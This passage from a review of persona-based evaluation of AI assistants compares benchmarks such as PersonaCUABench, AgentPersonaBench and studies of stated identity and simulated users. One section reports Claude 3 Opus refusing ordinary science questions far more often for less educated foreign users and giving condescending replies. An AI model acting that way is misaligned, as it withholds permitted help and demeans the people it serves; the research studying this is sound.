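| Source of the request | Task completion | Change from original | Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 |
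|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.689 | | 4.04 |
| Experts | 0.504 | −0.185 | 3.59 |
| Practical users | 0.445 | −0.243 | 3.33 |
| Young adults | 0.414 | −0.275 | 3.42 |
| Seniors | 0.402 | −0.287 | 3.10 |

The average over the four groups is 0.441, which is 0.248 lower (95 per cent interval 0.202 to 0.295) than with the original instruction. Every assistant did worse with every group, and the relative loss ranged from 28 to 45 per cent.

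#### Persona or rewriting

Much of this loss seems to occur with any persona, though this is an inference from the averages, not a finding that Li and colleagues report. Even the experts lost 0.185, while the best- and worst-served groups were only about 0.10 apart. If all four groups had done as well as the experts, the average would still have fallen by three-quarters as much as it did. The most likely cause is the rewriting of requests, which was done for all four groups.

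The instructions for rewriting make this more plausible. They tell the simulated user to describe a situation instead of listing steps, and to name a website only if such a person would know and care about it. They forbid copying the original's sentences, order or structure, and allow the user to leave things out. But the score still depends on the original requirements. In one health task, the original instruction named three businesses, and a simulated senior asked for a gym nearby instead. Kimi K3 found a different gym, which satisfied the user but failed every requirement.

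PersonaCUABench has no control condition in which the same model rewrites each instruction under the same rules but without a profile. If completion fell to about 0.5 in that condition, rewriting alone would explain a loss as large as the experts'.

PersonaChatBench has a similar control, a neutral user played by the same simulator without a persona. Relative to that user, the health personas changed the average score by −4.8 to +2.2 points, and the coding personas by −7.1 to +1.0. This gives the inference some support, but the tasks are very different, and in these domains the personas start from a shared opening instead of writing their own.

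#### Where assistants lost points

Li and colleagues found 1,230 runs in which an assistant scored lower with a persona than with the original instruction, and assigned each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Share of these runs |
|---|---|
| The assistant acted on what the user mentioned but still missed a requirement | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the missed requirements | 17.1% |
| The user asked the assistant to stop before the final step | 11.2% |
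| The assistant stopped early without such a request | 9.7% |
| The assistant ignored something the user mentioned | 2.1% |

They conclude that the main bottleneck is carrying what the user said through a long sequence of actions. The table is only moderate evidence for this, though it may be right. A requirement counts as mentioned even if the user only implied it, so some of the 59.9 per cent may be cases where rewriting had made a precise instruction vague. The labels are also uncertain. Two people checked a sample, and their agreement with the judge model on whether the user had mentioned a requirement was 0.47 and 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with it on whether the assistant had met a requirement was much higher, at 0.72 and 0.75, so the completion scores are more trustworthy than the explanation.

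In the 138 runs with requested stops, the user asked for a draft, wanted to review the result or planned to finish the job personally, so the assistant failed the task by following the user's instructions. These runs matter more than their share suggests because each lost a full point, whereas failures on information tasks often lost only part of one. If all 138 counted as successes, the average fall would shrink by roughly a fifth, from 0.248 to about 0.20.

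Requested stops also distort the comparison between groups. They caused 20.2 per cent of the experts' losses but only 3.5 per cent of the young adults', so the checker makes the assistants look worse at serving experts than they were. In professional tasks such as hiring, experts had the lowest completion of any group, at 0.36, compared with 0.45 for seniors. The requested stops slightly weaken the inference about rewriting, because part of the experts' loss comes from the kind of help the simulated experts asked for.

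A checker can also pass a run that should fail. One young user wanted a cheap place for a group to stay and a link in the group chat. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found a place but didn't send the link, and the run passed because the checker tested only the search criteria.

Satisfaction ratings don't solve this problem, because the same model plays the user and gives the rating. In the hiring task where the simulated senior wants a fixed price first, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both stopped before sending the offer. The senior rated MiniMax 5 out of 5 and DeepSeek 2 out of 5, and in DeepSeek's run the senior still wanted the hire to go through.

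#### Two attempts to recover the loss

Li and colleagues reran the test with GPT-6 Astra and the same opening requests, but this time showed the assistant each user's profile. Completion fell by 0.027 on information tasks and rose by 0.028 on action tasks, though the interval for action tasks includes zero. Astra wrote longer answers for experts and shorter ones for seniors, and the answers for seniors met fewer requirements. The profiles' failure to help is not very surprising, because a profile describes the user but doesn't contain the details missing from the request.

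In another rerun, Astra had to ask at least one question before acting. Completion with personas still didn't improve, going from 0.434 to 0.421. Asking questions should have worked better, since the simulated user has the original instruction and can supply what it left out.

The simulated users were partly to blame. In the main experiment, only 24 per cent of the assistants' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had omitted. Across all questions, 78 per cent of the simulated users' replies added details absent from the task, and 9 per cent contradicted it. In one task, an assistant asked which year the user meant. All four personas answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed.

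Requiring the assistant to ask questions lowered completion even when the original instruction was complete. On action tasks with the original wording, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472. In the five runs that went from pass to fail, the simulated user had made up a new condition, such as a different year. This is a weakness of the test, but it's poor evidence that assistants should ask real people fewer questions, because real users can also give confused answers but usually know details such as the year they want to travel.

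### Attributes that matter only for some tasks

Most details in a simulated user's profile may have no detectable effect on a given task. In a MatrAIx study from August 2026, Li and colleagues had simulated users all ask GPT-4o mini for a multi-day meal plan and then say how likely they were to follow it. For the users that GPT-5.5 played, the team tested whether any of 82 persona attributes was associated with giving the most common answer.

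None of the 82 attributes had a statistically significant association with whether simulated users said they would follow the plan, although some differences looked large. For example, 66 per cent of simulated empty nesters said they would follow it, compared with 46 per cent of simulated career changers. A few large differences among 82 attributes are likely by chance alone, so the team used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those a researcher accepts. The lowest corrected value, or q, was 0.51, while researchers usually require 0.05 or less.

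This doesn't establish that the assistant serves everyone equally well. The test measured a stated intention rather than the quality of the plan, so a plan that ignored an allergy could still have scored well if the simulated user didn't notice. The test also used only one simulator model and could have missed small effects or effects that depend on a combination of attributes.

The same project found a clear effect in a task with OpenBB, a financial research tool. The persona's level of trust made a consistent difference with each of the three models that played the users: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.23 and 0.36. All the q-values were below 10⁻⁸, and the order of the four levels of trust was the same for all three models.

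Li and colleagues think that persona effects are clearest when an attribute bears directly on the task. This fits the PersonaChatBench result, where changing only the patient's trust barely affected how many points a consultation covered. Trust can change how a person reacts to financial software without changing how many symptoms that person reports to a doctor. However, the OpenBB result is mainly evidence about the simulated users. A model told to be distrustful will probably respond differently from one told to be trusting, whatever the quality of the software.

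### Bundled attributes and a single simulator

None of these experiments shows that age, education or any other demographic attribute causes an assistant to perform worse. PersonaCUABench varies age together with education, income and work, and Deng and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't isolate individual traits either. To isolate age, an experiment would have to compare two simulated users whose profiles differ only in age, and repeat the comparison with many other profiles.

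The group averages in PersonaCUABench also depend on very few personas, one per group in each domain. In technology, completion was 0.88 with the original instruction, 0.79 with the expert and 0.36 with the senior. The last figure comes from one simulated senior and four tasks, so it is weak evidence of a serious failure to serve older people. The "practical" persona in travel is a recent immigrant with a language barrier, so a low score there could reflect language rather than deadlines. Testing more assistants makes the result for these 44 personas more precise, but it doesn't show how assistants would do with other seniors or other immigrants.

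PersonaCUABench uses one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to play every user, which adds another uncertainty. Among the runs where assistants lost points, requirements the user hadn't mentioned were the main cause in 22.9 per cent of those with seniors and 6.2 per cent of those with experts. Real older people may also leave more unsaid, but the difference could equally come from a stereotype in how Terra simulates them. If so, testing 20 assistants instead of nine would reproduce it. Repeating the experiment with other simulator models, as MatrAIx did, would show whether the result depends on Terra, though several models could share the stereotype.

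All three teams limit what they claim about real populations. Deng and colleagues write of their personas, "Their prevalence and combinations in real populations remain unmeasured." In PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues also warn that "simulated satisfaction ratings cannot replace feedback from real users". The MatrAIx paper recommends its method for screening before release, but Li and colleagues write that "Human studies remain necessary before applying conclusions to real populations". The results are therefore evidence against a claim of stability across the personas tested, and a guide to what developers should test with people, but they don't support claims about subgroups such as real seniors or real patients.

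The three projects are also not independent. Xiaomin Li and Yuexing Hao organised MatrAIx and are the corresponding authors of both benchmarks, and several other researchers worked on more than one project. PersonaCUABench takes all 37 of its profile attributes from the MatrAIx schema, and PersonaChatBench draws on MatrAIx for its coding and mathematics personas. If that schema omits something important about how people ask for help, all three projects could miss it.

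## Experiments that change only wording or stated identity

A persona affects much more than wording in a full conversation, so some researchers use a simpler test with one message and one answer. They ask the same question but change either its wording or the user's stated identity, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from that change.

This precision depends on stopping after the first answer. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of the company's own models, points out that nobody can replay a whole chat with only the user's name changed, because the user's later messages depend on the first answer. A test that stops there therefore can't show whether an assistant would have recovered from a bad first answer by asking a question.

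Suppose a retired farmer asks about a medicine. His message may be short, with few commas and a regional phrase. These features are its *implicit style*. Or it may begin "I'm 74 and left school at 15", which is *stated identity*. Every message has a style, but few people describe themselves to a chatbot this way.

### One benchmark in 1,200 styles

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, tested style on a large scale. They took 100 short character descriptions, such as a taxi driver switching to electric cars, and made 12 variants of each by adding one attribute:

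- native language: Chinese, English or Spanish
- gender or sexual identity: male, female or LGBTQ+
- education: less than high school, high school or college
- age: teenager, adult or elderly

A language model then played each of the 1,200 personas and rewrote benchmark questions in that persona's words, with instructions to keep the key information and add nothing. The questions came from CoQA (questions about a passage), CosmosQA (multiple-choice common sense) and DS-1000 (data science programming problems). Ten open models from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families answered the rewritten questions.

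The researchers had a model check whether a reader could still work out the correct answer from each rewritten text, and dropped the texts that failed. They also had the same model rewrite everything in standard American English, and compared the persona versions with that one. This control, which PersonaCUABench lacks, should reveal any drop in scores caused by rewriting itself.

In one CoQA passage, a woman awaiting surgery gets soup from a Chinese neighbour. In one persona's version, the woman can only say "hello" in Chinese but is learning more words and "started with 'thank you'". The model under test was asked for the first phrase she learns and answered "ni hao", which means hello. The correct answer, "thank you", is in the text, though some human readers would probably make the same mistake.

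#### How large the gaps are

Truong and colleagues compare the highest-scoring quarter of personas with the lowest-scoring quarter. They report average gaps of 20, 11 and 28 "percentage points" on the three benchmarks, but these are almost certainly relative changes. The chart they cite shows percentage changes relative to the standard-English version, and the absolute drops for their example model, Qwen 3 32B, are much smaller.

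| Benchmark | Reported average gap | Qwen 3 32B, best and worst quarters | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (similarity to the correct answer) | 20 | 0.14 and 0.12 | 0.02 | 14% |
| CosmosQA (accuracy) | 11 | 0.78 and 0.73 | 0.05 | 6% |
| DS-1000 (accuracy) | 28 | 0.18 and 0.12 | 0.06 | 33% |

An average absolute gap of 28 points would hardly be possible on DS-1000, because the highest accuracy on the original problems was about 41 per cent and the smallest model scored about 3 per cent. But even a drop of 6 points, from 18 to 12 per cent, means that the model solves a third fewer problems.

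Part of the gap is also luck, because the researchers chose the two groups by their scores. If the scores varied only by chance, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 point, the averages of the top and bottom quarters would still differ by about 2.5 points. Sorting the personas by their scores on half of the questions and comparing the groups on the other half would avoid this problem.

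Agreement between models is better evidence of a real effect. Across the 1,200 personas, the correlation between different models' scores was 0.84 on CoQA, 0.44 on DS-1000 and 0.07 on CosmosQA. The models mostly did badly with the same personas on CoQA, but on CosmosQA the styles that one model handles badly are almost no help in predicting which ones another will handle badly.

However, all ten models read the same rewritten texts. A text that had lost information would lower every model's score, so the high correlation on CoQA could come from damaged passages as well as from unfamiliar styles. How to interpret the correlation therefore depends heavily on the entailment check. In a trial with 77 deliberately altered CoQA answers, Gemma 3 27B, the checker used for the main results, wrongly accepted 13 per cent, while Qwen 3 32B accepted none. The trial didn't cover programming problems, where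 it is harder to judge whether a text still implies the right code.

Truong and colleagues call their estimates conservative because scores usually fell further when they put back texts the two checkers disagreed on. But scores would also fall if many of the disputed texts had lost information.

#### Education and age

In tests of Llama 3 8B on CosmosQA, Truong and colleagues found that adding different attributes to one base persona changed accuracy by up to 0.12, while the 100 base personas differed by at most 0.09. They report the same pattern for the other models and conclude that demographic additions matter more than the rest of the description. The comparison is uneven, because 0.12 is the widest of 100 ranges and 0.09 is a single range. Even if every score were a random draw from one normal distribution, the widest range among 100 groups of 12 would tend to be slightly larger than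 the range of 100 single scores.

The list of the worst personas is more convincing. Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. Truong and colleagues count nine of them as "less than high school-educated" and four as "elderly", although their printed list has eight and five. Either count is far above chance, because each attribute is one of 12 and would be expected about once among 14 personas.

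These results count against a claim of stability across these 1,200 styles, but they don't support claims about demographic subgroups, such as that assistants serve real people with little schooling badly. The rewriting model was told only that the writer had little schooling, and it supplied the style itself. Truong and colleagues say that they are studying the models' own assumptions about language, and that their personas are not meant to represent how demographic groups write.

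### Paraphrases by age, gender and fluency

An earlier study shows that a paraphrase can easily change more than style. In *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors*, Arora, Karimi and Flek (2025) had Llama 2 13B rewrite the situations in 1,954 questions about social life in the styles of different ages and genders. The style of people under 20 lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 57.9 to 54.6 per cent and Mistral 7B's from 66.4 to 64.0. The other five styles each lowered Llama 2's accuracy by less than 2 points. When the prompt included two worked examples, Llama 2 was more accurate with the middle-aged style (64.7 per cent) than with the original wording (62.4).

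Most of these differences are small relative to the standard error of about 1 point on each score. The young style was also close to a caricature, with the word "totally" appearing 753 times. The researchers found that a quarter of the paraphrases had changed the meaning among questions the models got wrong in both the male and the female version. The share rose to 36 per cent among questions wrong only in the female version, often because Llama 2 had added acts of kindness or politeness. Arora and colleagues compared the paraphrases with the original text and had no neutral paraphrase as a control, so some of the loss they attribute to style may come from faulty rewriting.

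Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used newer models and real requests in *Lost in Translation*. The requests were writing tasks, such as drafting a message, that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese. Qwen3-32B translated each one into English at set levels from 1 to 4 on five scales: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). For 34 open-weight models, answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of five for each extra point on a scale.

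In the same data, making the model ten times larger added only about 0.21 points. If the effect of the most influential scale is linear, moving from its lowest to its highest level makes a difference of about 0.42 points, as much as making the model a hundred times larger.

Content and mechanics had the largest effects, but they need different interpretations. At the lowest level of content, Qwen was told to express vague ideas with little grasp of the topic, so the assistant received a poorer request. The judge model also saw a full translation of the original, and may have marked answers down for leaving out details that the assistant never received. The effect of mechanics is better evidence about style, because a spelling mistake rarely changes what somebody wants. However, when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly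 worse answers.

This study comes closer than the other two to supporting a claim about a subgroup, because Chinese speakers made these requests. But Qwen wrote the English, and people learning English may make different mistakes.

### Telling the assistant who is asking

The best-known experiment on stated identity puts a short biography of the user before each question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions from SciQ, a science exam dataset, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. All three models did worse on TruthfulQA when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English.

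Most of these biographies mix stated identity with style. The less educated American, Jimmy, says he "didn't get much schoolin'", while the educated one, a neuroscientist from Boston, writes in polished English. A smaller experiment separates the two better by using pairs of biographies that have very similar language and the same hobbies and differ only in level of education.

| Percentage correct | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
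|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |

Claude 3 Opus scored about 25 points lower on science questions when the Iranian user had less education. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama 3 did worse on SciQ with any biography, and it did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that Claude 3 Opus's performance is stable across users, but it doesn't show that language models in general perform worse for people with little education.

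Refusals explain some of Claude's errors. Across the experiments, it declined to answer 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. It told a Russian villager that a question about ovulation was unrelated to his interests, such as fishing and folk music.

Claude may also have mistaken the user's biography for a role it should play, because the prompt contained only the biography and a question. When a villager asked about investing, it replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Poole-Dayan and colleagues classify replies like this as condescending or mocking, and a real user might well find them insulting. The researchers acknowledge that their setup is unusual and that their generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results.

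#### Changing only the name

Eloundou and colleagues tested the effect of a user's first name, which real assistants often have. ChatGPT can remember it, and in 2024 had access to a name in about 15 per cent of chats. The researchers took the first messages of real conversations, including 1.1 million from ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and generated answers as if the user had a typically male or female name, or one typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans.

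"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" tested six OpenAI models and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality when only the user's name changed. The researchers also counted pairs of answers that reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. Because answers vary by chance, they subtracted the pairs that reversed the stereotype. The net rate for gender was below 0.1 per cent overall, and it exceeded 2 per cent only when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a story.

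This study estimates the average effect of a name across real requests from ChatGPT users, so it bears more directly on a population claim than the others do. It doesn't show that women and men get equally good help. If they ask different questions, or word them differently, giving the same message two names removes that difference, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge.

### When style and stated identity give different results

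Three studies from 2026 compared several signals of identity on the same tasks. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the instruction was in African American English. However, the study used only one instruction per dialect, and both dialect versions included a plea for help that the standard-English version lacked. The plea may also have reduced refusals.

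Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, on advice and writing tasks. They compared answers by age, gender and race across 24 combinations of task and attribute. When users stated their identity in the message, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations. Answers differed significantly in 9 when the cue was an earlier chat written by a real person from the group, and in 1 when it was a name in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model).

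A test that uses only stated identity may therefore exaggerate how much demographic differences matter in ordinary use. The figure for real chats is uncertain, because there were only five chats per group and the researchers didn't control the topics.

The direction of a gap can also depend on how race is signalled. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether an employer had broken the law. They signalled race through a name, a dialect, an earlier chat or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two signals produced clear gaps between Black and White users in opposite directions. About a third of the time, a developer who used only one signal would have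 reached a different conclusion from the one most signals supported.

GPT-5.2 is the newest proprietary model in these experiments, so the experiments are weak evidence about the size of the gaps in the leading assistants of late 2026. They do show that a claim of generalisation can fail even within one demographic group, because stable results across names don't imply stable results across dialects.

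Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99 per cent of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 10 per cent of the time from dialect. OLMo 2 never identified them from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. Wording can affect an answer even when the model shows no sign of having inferred the user's race.

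## Tests of whether simulated people behave as their profiles say

A comparison between personas is informative only if the model plays each one as written. Researchers can check a simulated user against its profile (persona adherence) or against real people who fit the profile (human fidelity). Adherence is much easier to check because the test requires no human participants, but a simulated user can pass it by acting out a stereotype.

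### Acting on a trait that the task never mentions

*AgentPersonaBench* (October 2026) measures how well a model follows a profile mainly by what the model does. It picks one or more traits to test, then draws a complete profile, with hundreds of attributes, of a person who has them. The model plays this person on an everyday errand whose description doesn't name those traits.

For a vegan diet, the task is to choose a meal, and it has four versions. In the survey, the model answers three questions that each offer two plant-based dishes and two meat dishes, so random answers would pass one time in eight. In the chat, a scripted assistant suggests dinners and keeps offering the simulated person animal products. On a restaurant website and in a desktop ordering program, the model places an order and a rule checks the ingredients. Rules like this decide nearly four-fifths of the benchmark's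 checks, and a model judges the rest, where the only evidence is what the simulated person wrote.

The designers tested 20 models on 2,460 tasks. The table shows the best model from each of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the lowest-scoring model, and two models that other benchmarks use to simulate users.

| Percentage of tasks passed | One trait | Three traits | Chat tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
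| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.7 | 82.8 | 79.6 | 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.0 | 80.9 | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.8 | 51.8 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.4 | 45.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.8 | 36.4 | 42.0 | 50.5 |

GPT-5.6 Terra played every user in PersonaCUABench, and GPT-6 Luna played most of the users in PersonaChatBench. The two models' low scores don't apply directly to these benchmarks. PersonaChatBench uses short cards that describe behaviour, which are probably easier to follow than one attribute among hundreds. But when a model overlooks a trait, two personas that should differ behave more alike, so both studies may have understated some differences between personas.

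The weaker models did much worse when a task checked three traits at once, but this could happen even if keeping one trait didn't make the others harder to keep. If GPT-6 Luna kept each trait 74 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would keep all three 41 per cent of the time, close to its actual score of 46 per cent.

Adherence in one setting is also a poor guide to adherence in another. The designers compared six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios, each of which had a version in all four settings. GPT-6 Astra passed at least 80 per cent of the scenarios in each setting, but passed only 64 per cent in all four. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 86 per cent in the surveys, but only 38 per cent in all four settings. Part of this inconsistency is chance, since repeated runs of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same tasks gave the same result only 74 to 92 per cent of the time. But all six models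 did better in the surveys than in the desktop software, so a survey, the easiest check to run, probably overstates how well a model will keep to its profile elsewhere.

Models sometimes made choices that didn't fit the profile, even when they were able to do the task. In one task, the simulated person distrusts social media and has to choose apps for a new device. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 handled the device well but chose apps for photo-sharing and public feeds. In another kind of failure, a model playing a primary-school pupil solves a problem with formal algebra. A developer testing a tutor would want to catch this, because testing with a pupil who already knows the answer is unlikely to expose the tutor's faults.

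The choice of traits seriously limits the benchmark's use for studying demographic diversity. 1,404 of the tasks concern interests such as food, sport and media, but only 22 concern demographic attributes and 6 concern professional ones. The benchmark also allows no exceptions to a trait. Some people who call themselves vegan would give in to the scripted assistant, and jazz fans sometimes buy pop records, so a model that reproduced real people perfectly might still fail some tasks.

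### Audits of simulated conversations

The MatrAIx team ran a smaller test in August 2026, with 400 trials of ten behavioural attributes in surveys, chats, websites and apps. Li and colleagues report that the simulated user either expressed the behaviour or correctly suppressed it in 366 trials (91.5 per cent). Combining these two kinds of success can overstate how well a simulator follows its profiles, because a model that is polite by default will suppress rudeness whatever the profile contains. The average can also hide a weak attribute, since each attribute had about 40 trials and a single one could in principle account for all 34 failures.

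In PersonaChatBench, Deng and colleagues audit whole conversations, checking whether the simulated user follows its persona card and stays consistent with the facts it may use. A patient described as private who volunteers his entire medical history fails the first check, and one who invents an allergy fails the second. The second check is useful even to developers with no interest in personas, because it can catch cases where an assistant loses marks unfairly over facts the simulator made up, as happened in PersonaCUABench.

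Passing the audit doesn't guarantee that a conversation is informative, because a simulated user may leave without voicing any of its persona's needs.

#### What a model can establish by judging another model

A model judge is well suited to finding contradictions, because the evidence is in the transcript, where a person can check it. Judging character is harder. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which judges had to recognise which role a speaker was playing. The best model was right about 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 91 per cent for people.

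A model judge's agreement with human raters can also look better than it is. The MatrAIx team had six people rate profiles that a model had extracted from real people's texts, and compared their ratings with those of two model judges. Claude Opus 4.8 was within one point of the human average in 94 per cent of comparisons, and GPT-5.5 in 79 per cent. But the overall human average was 4.1 out of 5, so a judge that gave every profile a 4 would often have come within a point too.

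A more basic problem is that the judge has no real impatient customers to compare with the simulated one. It has only the profile, the transcript and what it has learned about impatient people, probably from much the same kinds of text as the simulator. When the two models agree, the simulated customer fits a description they share. That makes the test valid for this persona, but it doesn't show whether real impatient customers behave that way.

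### How a stereotype can pass

Suppose that 30 per cent of customers over 65 and 20 per cent of younger customers ask an assistant to repeat an instruction. If a model simulates these customers by making every older one ask and no younger one, a judge that shares the stereotype would find them perfectly consistent with their profiles, even though the difference between the groups would have grown from 10 percentage points to 100. A measured gap between personas could therefore be too large because the model relies on stereotypes, or too small because it overlooks traits in the profiles.

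Demographic differences in people's judgments are often small. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that persona variables, including demographic ones, explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's answers in existing datasets of subjective judgments. If that is typical, a faithful simulator given only age, gender and education should produce users who disagree nearly as much within a demographic group as across groups. A simulator fails this test if its older users all sound alike, even if each one sounds old.

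In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments with LLMs*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to judge how polite or offensive texts were. Telling a model the demographics of the people whose ratings it was meant to predict did not consistently bring its answers closer to theirs, and sometimes made its predictions less accurate.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. When a model answered as a member of a group, its answers were often closer to what outsiders imagine members would say than to what members said, and they varied less than real members' answers. These three studies are only indirect evidence about how current models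 play customers or patients, because they used models that are now several generations old and measured opinions and judgments.

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, April 2026) also found exaggeration in simulated customers. Models given an instruction such as "you are an angry customer" wrote stage directions, including sniffling, and listed several demands in a neat structure. An auditor would probably still accept such a customer as angry. Different models also behaved very differently when given the same instruction. Some τ-bench tasks include instructions like these, and removing them raised the assistant's average success rate from 61 to 68 per cent in retail tasks but made almost no difference in airline tasks.

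### Age and nationality in generated profiles

Flattening can begin before a model acts out a persona, because a model that writes profiles may keep producing the same few kinds of people. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, September 2026) compares three sets of profiles. The first came from participants in PRISM, the study of preferences about AI. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the second by summarising the posts of 826 users of the social network Bluesky. The third came from a simple prompt that asked for a fake user profile and included a few examples.

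The measure of variety was entropy, which rises as people spread more evenly over more categories. For age, entropy was 2.462 in the PRISM data, 2.129 in the Bluesky profiles and 0.644 in the profiles from the simple prompt. If these values are in bits, raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common categories that would be just as varied. The table uses this conversion.

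| Equivalent number of equal categories | PRISM participants | Bluesky profiles | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Country of birth | 20.1 | 12.2 | 1.9 |
| Employment | 4.9 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Religion | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A developer who just asked a model for varied people would get about as much variety in birthplace as if they were split evenly between two countries. But most benchmarks in this field draw age or occupation from statistics or fixed lists, so they should avoid the most severe lack of variety. When the three researchers used profiles to train small models to recommend films, the census-based Nemotron profiles worked almost as well as the Bluesky ones. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.452 with Nemotron, 0.456 with Bluesky and 0.408 with the simple prompt.

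High entropy is evidence of coverage but doesn't make a set of profiles representative. The Bluesky profiles describe only people who post on Bluesky, and some of their details are unsupported. Claude Opus 4.8 checked 1,288 claims in 50 of the profiles against the original posts and found support for 88 per cent. A smaller check by people gave almost the same figure. None of these measurements shows how a model behaves when it plays one of the profiles.

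### Five office workers and their simulated days

Habits and routines are harder to check than opinions, because few researchers have records of what a person did all day. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected such records for *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* by placing 11 cameras in a shared office for a working week. Five people were present often enough to study, for about seven hours a day on about four days each. The researchers sorted what these people did into six activities, such as using a computer, talking or having a meal.

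They then had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash simulate a working day for each of the five people. Some simulations used only the person's name and pronouns. Others added a persona the person had written, a description inferred from the recordings, or two complete real days as examples. Another version mostly drew each activity from the person's own statistics, such as how often a conversation followed computer work, instead of having the language model choose it. A hybrid version combined these statistics with the model's choices.

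| Information used | Error in time per activity | Changes of activity per day | Variation from day to day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns | 0.21 | 13.7 | 0.058 |
| Persona the person wrote | 0.24 | 15.9 | 0.043 |
| Persona inferred from recordings | 0.19 | 11.7 | 0.064 |
| Persona and two real days | 0.22 | 13.3 | 0.044 |
| The person's own statistics | 0.010 | 64.7 | 0.018 |
| Real people | 0 | 26.7 | 0.097 |

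The error in the second column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the simulated and real shares of time are identical. The last column uses the same measure to compare a person's days with each other.

The personas made little difference. Simulations based on people's own descriptions of themselves matched how those people spent their time no better than simulations based on a name and pronouns. Even records of two complete real days barely helped. The statistical method closely matched the share of time spent on each activity, but its simulated people changed activity more than twice as often as the real ones. It also had an advantage, because the researchers calculated its statistics from the same recordings they used to judge the results.

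Every method, including the hybrid, which isn't in the table, produced people whose days were too alike. This flattening differs from the kind in Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's study, since here a single person is too consistent. A test that gives each persona only one conversation can't detect it. If simulated customers are similarly predictable, repeating a conversation with the same persona will make an assistant look more reliable than it would be with a real customer, who may be patient one day and rushed the next.

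Cheng and colleagues also found that the error was smaller when they averaged the five people before comparing them with the simulation, because individual errors partly cancelled out. A simulation can therefore give a realistic average day while misrepresenting the people in it. The study covers five people in one office, and the researchers don't generalise beyond them. Its measurements are most relevant to assistants that depend on daily routines, such as scheduling meetings or sending reminders.

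### Specifying how often, instead of what kind of person

One proposed remedy is to give the simulator less to infer. Konnelly and colleagues (October 2026) drew on sociolinguistics, where a persona is a social type that emerges from how someone talks. They described eight customers, such as an anxious inquirer and a busy multitasker, in two ways. The first used adjectives, a short description and sample phrases. The second set a level (none, low, medium or high) for each of eight features, including hedging, questions, filler words and capital letters, and added explicit rules of behaviour. Neither version relied on demographic labels, so the study doesn't directly test whether setting levels works better than using a label such as "aged 70".

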